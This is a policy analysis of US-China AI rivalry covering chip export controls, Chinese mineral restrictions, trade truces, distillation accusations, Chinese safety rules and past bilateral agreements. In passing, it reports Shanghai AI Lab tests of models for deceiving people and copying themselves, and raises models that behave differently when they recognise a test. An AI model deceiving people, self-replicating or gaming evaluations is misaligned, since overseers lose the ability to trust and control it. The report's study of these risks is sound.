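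Changes in the limits may be a better guide to Washington's aim than the limits themselves. If officials wanted to keep China below some dangerous level of computing power, they would keep the threshold fixed as chips improved. From October 2023, BIS presumed that it would refuse exports to China of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. In January 2026, it raised that figure to 21,000, by which time American companies had moved on to chips well above it. Kessler defended the change by saying that controls should "evolve with changes in technology". On this evidence, Washington will let China's computing power grow as long as America's stays well ahead. That aim is milder than containment, but the two countries are still competing over relative position, and China can satisfy the United States only by staying behind.

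## What China does: counter-restrictions, chip purchases and AI safety policy

China has responded to the American controls by restricting exports of minerals that foreign industries need and limiting how many American chips its own companies may buy. Over the same years, it has regulated AI at home and funded research on catastrophic risks. Beijing had self-interested reasons for both the restrictions, which look like rivalry, and the safety work, which looks like shared concern.

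### Restrictions on minerals

China refines nearly all of the world's primary gallium and most of its germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radio and power chips, and germanium in fibre-optic cables and infrared cameras. In July 2023, nine months after the first American controls on AI chips, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of either metal would need a licence. Applicants must name the final user, so officials can refuse or delay sales to one country while allowing sales to others.

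In December 2024 the ministry went further and stopped allowing exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle" and tightened checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The table lists the main Chinese measures beside the foreign actions that came just before them.

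| Announced | Chinese measure | What came before | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, three days earlier | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending certain minerals to the United States, and all dual-use goods to its military | American controls on high-speed memory, one day earlier | Mineral ban paused to 27 January 2027; military ban in force |
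| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths; ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | Trump's worldwide tariffs, two days earlier | Licences in force; ban on the 16 paused to 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and industrial diamonds | American restrictions on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries, ten days earlier | Paused to 10 January 2027 |

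These gaps are so short that the Chinese measures were almost certainly responses to American actions. But officials could hardly have drafted the October 2025 scheme in ten days, so they had probably prepared it earlier and waited for an occasion to use it. American actions therefore explain the timing of the measures better than they explain China's decision to develop them.

The October scheme borrowed from American export controls, which cover many chips made abroad with American technology. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or AI research with possible military uses. China paused the scheme before its main provisions took effect.

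The mineral controls have not visibly stopped the production of AI chips, which consist mostly of silicon. They matter more for the lasers, power supplies and precision motors in data centres and chip factories. Some buyers found other routes, and American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped within months of the 2024 ban. The rare earth controls hurt carmakers more, because electric motors need strong magnets. Ford briefly closed a factory in Chicago in 2025 because it ran short of magnets.

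China's restrictions on rare earth exports also reduced its own exporters' sales, and they gave foreign governments a reason to fund rival mines and refineries. Accepting these losses made China's threat to restrict supply believable, and Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 as part of a deal on magnets. It is harder to infer Beijing's motives from the restrictions, because a government that only wanted to deter American restrictions would build much the same licensing system as one that wanted power over other countries' industries.

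### The truce of autumn 2025

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year, and soon afterwards it also suspended its ban on exporting gallium and similar materials to the United States. The United States suspended its rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries for a year, cut some tariffs and paused port fees on Chinese ships. Fortune (2025) reported that China would also end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain.

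The White House described a larger concession than China made. Its announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* reported that the White House thought general licences, which cover many shipments at once, would amount to the "de facto removal" of the older controls. China's commerce ministry issued only a high-level statement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. China kept the licensing system, so it could make the licences harder to get at any time.

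The presidents did not extend the truce when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the summit was mainly meant to reaffirm the Busan promise to avoid major escalation, and did not appear to have done so. Bessent announced an extension of only two months on 23 September, the day before Xi met Trump in Washington. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things".

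Both governments then changed their rules to match. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the subsidiaries rule on hold from 9 November. The same day, China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended its pause on the export ban for the 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), though exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply those organisations.

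China's pause on its gallium ban was due to end on 27 November, less than two weeks after BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad. The commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against that rule, and letting the pause lapse would have been an easy one. Instead, on 24 November, the ministry extended the pause for two months. A Chinese trade researcher called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

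Beijing passed up a chance to retaliate but could still do so soon. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stressed in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirements and the ban on supplying the American military remained. The gallium pause outlasts the truce by 17 days, probably because officials added two months to each expiry date. The day after China's announcement, Washington said it planned new tariffs on major trading partners, including a 20% tariff on China.

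### Chips that China will not let in

Beijing began discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips in 2025. In July, soon after Washington promised to license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied the allegations. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told big technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China.

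China relaxed this policy slightly for the H200 in 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited quantities for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number Washington had approved by May. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that analysts thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

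Companies cannot bring all the chips they are allowed to buy into mainland China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. This helps explain the stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. By the estimates given earlier, admitting them would have increased China's computing power at the end of 2025 by about 30%.

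Prices give some idea of what the policy costs. In late October 2026, sellers on China's unofficial market wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or roughly $110,000 per chip including its share of the server. That was about three times the price a year earlier. American controls and strong demand explain part of the high price, but Beijing could have lowered it by allowing H200 imports.

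Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told DigiChina that officials had "slow-walked" earlier purchases while they argued over whether the chips would deepen dependence on the United States. She described a dispute between security officials, who want to use American chips only as a stopgap, if at all, and officials who put development first. In the same forum, Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out that buying more Nvidia chips would also make China more reliant on factories in Taiwan, which it claims as its territory.

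Under this policy, Chinese organizations still order and buy some Nvidia chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, although Beijing may not let the cards in. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist, according to procurement records cited in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Outsiders can check who is buying only when the buyer publishes its contracts.

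A government that expected lasting friendship with Washington would have little reason to reject useful chips and lose the computing power they provide. But depending on American chips would be dangerous for China even if it were not trying to win a contest, because Washington has already banned two Nvidia chips and later allowed them. Feith estimates that Huawei makes only a small fraction of America's output, so Beijing is willing to give up a lot of computing power for independence.

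### Keeping technology and people at home

China has also made it harder for AI know-how to leave the country. Its broadest step was adding 23 AI technologies to its export list in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information.

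Beijing has also intervened in deals. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, had moved to Singapore before the American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale in January, and in April the government ordered the companies to undo it. Founders now know that moving abroad may not be enough to let them sell to a foreign company, which could make it harder for Chinese start-ups to raise money.

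This is strong evidence against joint development, which would require the two countries to share researchers and know-how. It has little bearing on risk reduction, because engineers can explain how they test a model without selling their company or moving to the United States.

### Allegations of copying

American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The developer never sees the strong model's weights but can copy some of its skills much more cheaply than by developing them independently. Companies often distill their own models, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

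OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Chinese officials have called such accusations groundless. DeepSeek said in material published with its 2025 paper in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers could explain a general resemblance between the models, but not thousands of fake accounts, if Anthropic identified their owners correctly.

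DeepSeek greatly improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, so MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have made a large difference. DeepSeek's own alleged 150,000 exchanges look too few to account for most of its progress. These counts are an uncertain measure of the effect, because a few well-chosen questions can be worth many ordinary ones and Anthropic may not have caught every account.

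Outsiders can't easily check the accusations because the accusers hold the account records. The accusers also have a commercial interest in restrictions on their Chinese competitors. The records don't show that Beijing ordered the copying, and a company that wanted to save money would do it regardless of its government's views on AI diplomacy. If the allegations are true, they suggest that the American lead is more durable than the gap of a few months implies, because a lab that learns by copying a stronger model will struggle to overtake it.

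### Safety rules, tests and open models

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some respects, and some of its leading scientists study the dangers that worried the Americans in Geneva. The table covers each part of this work under the same three questions.

| Conduct | Was it costly? | Would China have done it anyway? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for public chatbots | Yes, in staff time and delayed launches | Yes, to control information | The rules, but rarely the test results |
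| Plan for faster AI legislation | Not yet | Probably, as AI spreads through the economy | Once a draft appears |
| Tests for extreme risks | Moderately | Less clearly | Yes, where labs publish their methods |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Very little | Perhaps not without foreign counterparts | Its events, but not its influence |
| Open release of model weights | Some lost revenue | Yes, to win users | Yes, by downloading the model |

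Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, they need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Human reviewers must check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still pass easily.

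These rules are therefore weak evidence that Beijing worries about losing control of AI, even though companies find them burdensome. But they do give Beijing a regulator with experience of holding back products, which Washington largely lacks. In September 2025, Chinese authorities published a voluntary framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Regulators could make parts of it into compulsory tests without building a new system.

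On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it, so the announcement is weak evidence that it will follow through. A draft law that required companies to test for extreme risks before release would be much stronger evidence.

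Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, already runs such tests. In July 2025 it published a study that examined Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceiving people and copying themselves. The study sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and found no model in the red. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Clark's view carries some weight because Anthropic has no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese lab.

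Safety testing restrains developers only if someone is prepared to act on a bad result. There is no well-known case of the Chinese government delaying a competitive Chinese model because it failed a test for extreme risks. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but these carry no penalties.

The China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China abroad. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, and introduced itself at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. It was founded partly to give foreigners an organisation to talk to, which is useful, but its existence is little guide to how strictly China will treat its own labs.

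Publishing model weights helps researchers cooperate across borders and makes it harder for governments to cooperate on preventing misuse. Researchers anywhere can build on an open Chinese model and test it for themselves, which diplomatic readouts and hotlines don't allow. But criminals can download it too, and the company can't recall their copies. A government very worried about misuse would think hard before letting companies publish the weights of their strongest models.

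### Whether Beijing wants safety or chips

Critics of AI talks suspect that China raises safety mainly to win relief from the chip controls. China's protest in Geneva and the complaints about export controls in the November *Qiushi* essay support that suspicion. But Singer thinks China's concern about extreme risks has grown since 2024.

China's treatment of the H200 weakens the critics' case. If Beijing mainly wanted American chips, it would probably have let in more of those it was already allowed to buy. It could still want other things from Washington, such as access to machines for making its own chips. The H200 policy is therefore strong evidence against the idea that Beijing is bargaining for more Nvidia chips, but only weak evidence against the idea that it wants the controls lifted.

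The timing also makes it hard to explain the safety work as a bargaining tactic. Shanghai AI Lab published its tests and the authorities published their framework in 2025, during the long gap in official talks. Work meant only to impress American negotiators would have made more sense during talks. Some of the safety work may have been meant for other foreign governments, and the new association probably was.

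Chinese experts' proposals in May 2026 were mostly about safety. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian thought a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on evaluation and joint exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods. She also warned that AI security should not become a reason to restrict open models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. Her proposals show that someone can want both safety cooperation and fewer American restrictions without using one as a pretext for the other. But she and Xiao are scholars and don't speak for the government.

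Chinese officials gained a more pressing reason to care about AI safety in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Lee says the Chinese government at first treated the model's hacking skills as American hype, or as an excuse to deny China access, but then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools for themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. This concern is probably sincere, because a country that fears attack has self-interested reasons to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

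China also has good reasons to build its own model comparable to Mythos. Lee expects Beijing to write rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, while speeding up their development, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead. Fear of American AI could therefore bring China to the talks but also make it less willing to slow down.

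## Whether earlier US-China agreements were kept

The AI promises of 2026 are too recent for either government to have clearly kept or broken them. Older agreements on hacking, military accidents and drugs have longer records and raise some of the same problems, such as conduct that is hard to see and private actors that governments only partly control.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

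In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), they also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

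The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, point out that it might not have covered attacks on arms manufacturers either, because a government could say it wanted their secrets for national security. At a 2015 news conference with Xi (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*), Obama said the question was "are words followed by actions?" and kept open the option of sanctions. According to Obama, Xi had said he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

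Outsiders could partly check this promise, because hackers leave traces on their victims' computers. The American security company FireEye followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives FireEye's monthly figures, which fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

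Security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping the agreement, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But FireEye also found that 13 groups had broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the agreement. It was unclear whether these breaches violated it. One group collected data on navigation software, which could help either a commercial business or a missile designer. Others entered the networks of companies connected with chipmaking, but FireEye did not see them steal anything.

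By late 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken its 2015 pledge. According to the South China Morning Post, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. In December, the Justice Department charged two men with acting in association with China's Ministry of State Security to hack companies in at least a dozen countries. *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* describes the alleged thefts as a violation of the 2015 pledge. China denied the accusations, and no court has tried the two men.

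Some American specialists were less sure. In April 2018, *Careful what you wish for*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement. It suggested that the word "knowingly" in its text might have encouraged Beijing to make its involvement easier to deny. The December charges were more direct evidence of a breach, because they linked the accused to a government ministry.

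### Why the hacking fell and then returned

Most of the decline in Chinese economic espionage came too early for the agreement to have caused it. The Cipher Brief counts more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement and only a handful later, which puts about two-thirds of the decline before the agreement. The Cipher Brief concludes that China agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted.

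American pressure fits the timing better. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with economic espionage, and FireEye's counts began to fall in the middle of that year. In summer 2015, news reports said Obama was preparing sanctions, and Beijing sent a senior Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate before Xi's visit. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the threat "seemed to have worked". But Xi was also bringing the army's hackers under tighter control and stopping officials from using state resources for their own purposes, which could have reduced the hacking without American pressure.

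The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing was already planning to move espionage from the army to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. The men charged in December 2018 allegedly broke into firms that manage other companies' data, so a single break-in could expose many clients. The number of break-ins could therefore fall while the amount of stolen information rose. But Joyce's agency probably saw more than any private company did, and he still thought the drop was dramatic.

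The decline in Chinese hacking was probably real, but American pressure and Xi's reforms probably explain more of it than the pledge does. The pledge may have helped it last. Segal and Laskai's other explanation for the return of hacking is that Beijing saw little to gain from restraint once Trump had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. They note that Chinese hackers had increased their attacks in Southeast Asia while reducing them in the United States, which suggests that Beijing was trying more to please Washington than to accept a general rule.

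The arrangements for carrying out the agreement did not last long either. The first talks, in December 2015, produced guidelines for requesting help, according to the Observer Research Foundation, but left the hotline procedures to be worked out later. The Trump administration replaced the talks with a broader dialogue in 2017, which is not known to have met after its first session.

An AI agreement could be much harder to check than the 2015 agreement on hacking. Victims of hacking could examine their own computers, and specialists still disagreed for years about whether China was complying. If a government trained a kind of model it had promised not to train, the other country's computers might contain no trace of the breach.

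### Calls that nobody answered

The two defence ministries signed their first agreement on accidents at sea and in the air in January 1998. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* provides for a two- or three-day meeting each year, working groups, and special meetings if both sides want them. It doesn't set up a telephone line or require anyone to respond in an emergency. Officials were supposed to agree later on practical details such as radio frequencies and hand signals, but Stars and Stripes reported that they never did. An American official blamed China's insistence on settling a definition first.

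On Sunday 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The American plane landed on China's Hainan Island, where the Chinese military held its 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, told The Wire China that the foreign ministry was not accepting the embassy's calls. According to an oral history published by ADST (2016), an American diplomatic history association, the ministry had "no one home" at about eight that morning. An embassy in a crisis may not know whether the ministry is empty or refusing its calls, but neither would have broken the 1998 agreement.

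China agreed to a defence hotline in November 2007. In March 2009, Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship, and the Pentagon tried to call. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, a former Pentagon adviser, told Fortune (2023). The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later. Fortune adds that the militaries' current agreement on crisis calls allows at least 48 hours for a response. A response within that time could still come long after an AI accident had done its damage.

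The next well-known failure came in February 2023, after American jets shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China openly refused, CNN (2023) reported. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue.

Washington wanted the call because relations were bad, which was also much of the reason Beijing refused it. The Congressional Research Service records that China also suspended military exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. The United States, too, suspended military contacts after China killed protesters in 1989, and it limited them after the 2001 collision.

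In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including those under the 1998 agreement. Officers had last met under that agreement in December 2021, according to VOV World. They met again in April 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported, after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts. In the two years from autumn 2021, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft, more than in the previous decade. China blamed American surveillance flights near its coast. The talks stopped when they might have been most useful, though their absence may not have caused the intercepts, since worsening relations could explain both.

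Chinese officers do take some calls during periods of tension. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Both sides had time to prepare for that conversation, but an official called during an accident may not know what has happened or what the leadership wants to say, and staying silent can seem safer than risking a wrong answer.

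For the AI incident channel, this suggests that the person on duty should be able to acknowledge a message without the leadership's permission. Written warnings would also help, because the other side can read and act on them without replying. In 2001, 2009 and 2023, American officials wanted a conversation, but a government reporting its own AI accident would already have the most important information and would mainly need the other side to receive it. However, officials who hesitate to answer a call before they know the facts may hesitate even more to send a warning.

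### Fentanyl as a case of working cooperation

Cooperation on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, has produced more visible results. In December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, so that chemists couldn't evade the law by slightly changing a molecule. China kept that promise in May 2019. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply, but the trade moved to ingredients that the promise did not cover, which Chinese companies sold to Mexican gangs that made the drug.

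China suspended counter-narcotics cooperation in August 2022, again because of Pelosi's visit, and resumed it after Woodside. It began controlling three more fentanyl ingredients in September 2024. In November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in Busan, it restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America, and the United States halved its tariff over fentanyl to 10%. Trump had imposed the tariff because he thought Beijing was doing too little. Chinese officials said their drug controls were among the strictest in the world and that Americans should deal with their own demand for drugs.

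The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, fell from about 76,000 in 2023 to 48,000 in 2024. In January 2026, it estimated that 73,000 people had died of overdoses of all drugs in the year to August 2025, about a fifth fewer than the year before. That month, the drug policy researchers Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues argued in *Science* that fentanyl had become scarcer, possibly because of Chinese action against suppliers of its ingredients.

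It is hard to say how much the diplomacy contributed to the decline in overdose deaths. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, a few months before the Woodside agreement, just as the improvement in hacking began before the hacking pledge. Wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone probably saved lives too. But China published new laws, and the United States granted some of China's requests for tariff relief. Cooperation of this kind doesn't require much trust, because each government can see part of what the other is providing.

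The Carnegie Endowment suggests something similar for AI, with each country improving safety separately because binding, enforceable agreements are "probably not possible right now". This approach would avoid the need to check a secret promise, but a country could still leave out measures that would slow its own labs.

### Two agreements from 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union were still adversaries when they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It required their warships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers met each year to review complaints, and continued to do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Ships still collided occasionally, but most naval historians think the agreement made dangerous encounters less common.

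The hotline between Washington and Moscow also worked in a crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to help it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war. A warning about a runaway AI model would have much the same purpose.

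The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Breaking the convention offered a military advantage, and inspectors had no right to enter the laboratories. Breaking the naval agreement would have gained the Soviet Union little, because its own sailors could die in a collision and the Americans would see what had happened.

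The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that AI agreements could fail in a similar way, since AI is hard to verify and a government could easily cheat. It recommends talks without a signed agreement. The argument is strong against unverified limits on AI capabilities but weaker against an agreement to exchange warnings, because a government gains nothing by ignoring a message about an attack that may be an accident.

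Even a warning agreement would differ from the naval one in ways that matter.

| | Warships in 1972 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Navies under government orders | Mostly private companies, and anyone who has downloaded a model |
| Who sees an incident | Usually both crews | Sometimes only the developer |
| What counts as an incident | Collisions, near misses and mock attacks | No agreed definition |
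| What the other side can check | Photographs, radar records and damage | Mainly records that the developer chooses to share |

An admiral could discipline a captain who broke the rules, but governments have much less control over AI companies and almost none over people abroad who download a model. Xi made a similar point in 2015 when he told Obama that he could not answer for everyone in China.

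Tech Policy Press points to Cold War satellite monitoring, inspections and data exchanges as an imperfect model for AI. Those methods worked best for large objects such as missile silos, and satellite images do not reveal the software inside a data centre or a command bunker.

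## How analysts weigh stated intentions against conduct

Analysts draw different conclusions from the same conduct by the two governments. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* treats the 2024 Geneva talks as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to seek American technology. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, credits the same talks with producing the statement on nuclear weapons later that year.

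### Conduct before words

Chris McGuire led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. He wrote shortly before the Beijing summit that China would not negotiate in good faith. Besides Geneva, he cites chip smuggling, the alleged copying of American models and China's record on arms control. He says leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way.

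McGuire gives the nuclear statement little weight because he thinks it covers the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen would be a counterexample only if one of the militaries gave something up to keep it.

McGuire wants to limit the talks to safety while applying "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks closing loopholes could extend it to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on America's. He says nobody could verify an agreement today, but expects better American models to help Washington catch cheating later. That is a lot to expect, because although the models might help American spies break into a Chinese data centre, a longer lead would not by itself show what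 was happening inside. McGuire's old job gave him a close view of Beijing's conduct, but he is also defending an approach he helped to run.

Republicans in Congress make a similar case but show less interest in talks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, urged Trump before the Washington summit to make no concessions and to tighten technology restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). In November he and another Republican chair published the report on American companies' use of Chinese models, announcing it as *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

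That title presents cheap, useful products as evidence of a hostile motive. But Lutnick defended H20 sales by saying they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. By that reasoning, Nvidia's sales would be an attack on China. Companies in both countries want customers who find it hard to leave. The spread of Chinese models is good evidence of commercial competition, but weak evidence of anything more hostile.

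Other members of Congress want more diplomacy. On the day Moolenaar issued his warning, three senior Democrats published an appeal for AI talks with China in *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued in November that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026).

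### Narrow talks between rivals

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce AI risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange some of what they learned. He thinks trust between them is unrealistic and unnecessary, but that talks can build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks.

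If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes loss of control seriously, American officials needn't believe it, but they can ask how Chinese labs test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A diplomat with prepared remarks would struggle to answer, while an engineer who had worked on the problem could answer in detail. This is a clever way to learn from statements that carry no commitment, because knowledge is harder to fake than concern. But it reveals little about intentions, since a government could employ excellent safety researchers and ignore them. Sheehan accepts that understanding doesn't guarantee action.

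He would judge each exchange by its balance of benefits. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. Singer, his colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, would share neither the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive information nor specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", which would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already in the news. He also thinks official talks matter because they give people in China a "green light from the top" to engage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to highlight Americans who favour talks, but it also quoted James Lewis, a former negotiator with China. Lewis rejected arms control as a model for now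 because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Chan and Sheehan hoped the November exchange would lead to regular talks and a way to discuss cross-border incidents, but neither was visibly working by early December.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should not be a negotiation. In their view, Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons and negotiated only when and how to say so. They also note McGuire's view that tighter export controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The two camps therefore agree more than their tone suggests, since both want safety talks that exclude chips. McGuire also wants to force China into an agreement that limits its AI.

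On the day that essay appeared, MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China can step back*, described the same talks as an "off-ramp" from the battle for AI supremacy. But the talks can do little to end that contest, because they exclude chips, open models and access to American models, which are what the two countries are competing over.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, wants the U.S. and Chinese governments to discuss slowing AI development. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that self-interest could replace trust, because an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten Communist Party rule. The paper quotes Bessent's objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank recommended asking the Chinese directly, but no public account of the September talks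 shows that anyone did, so Bessent's claim remains a guess, though perhaps a good one.

### The argument that race talk creates the race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that the two countries compete but doubt that they are racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China talks or acts in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They worry that China may feel compelled to race if American talk of a race persists.

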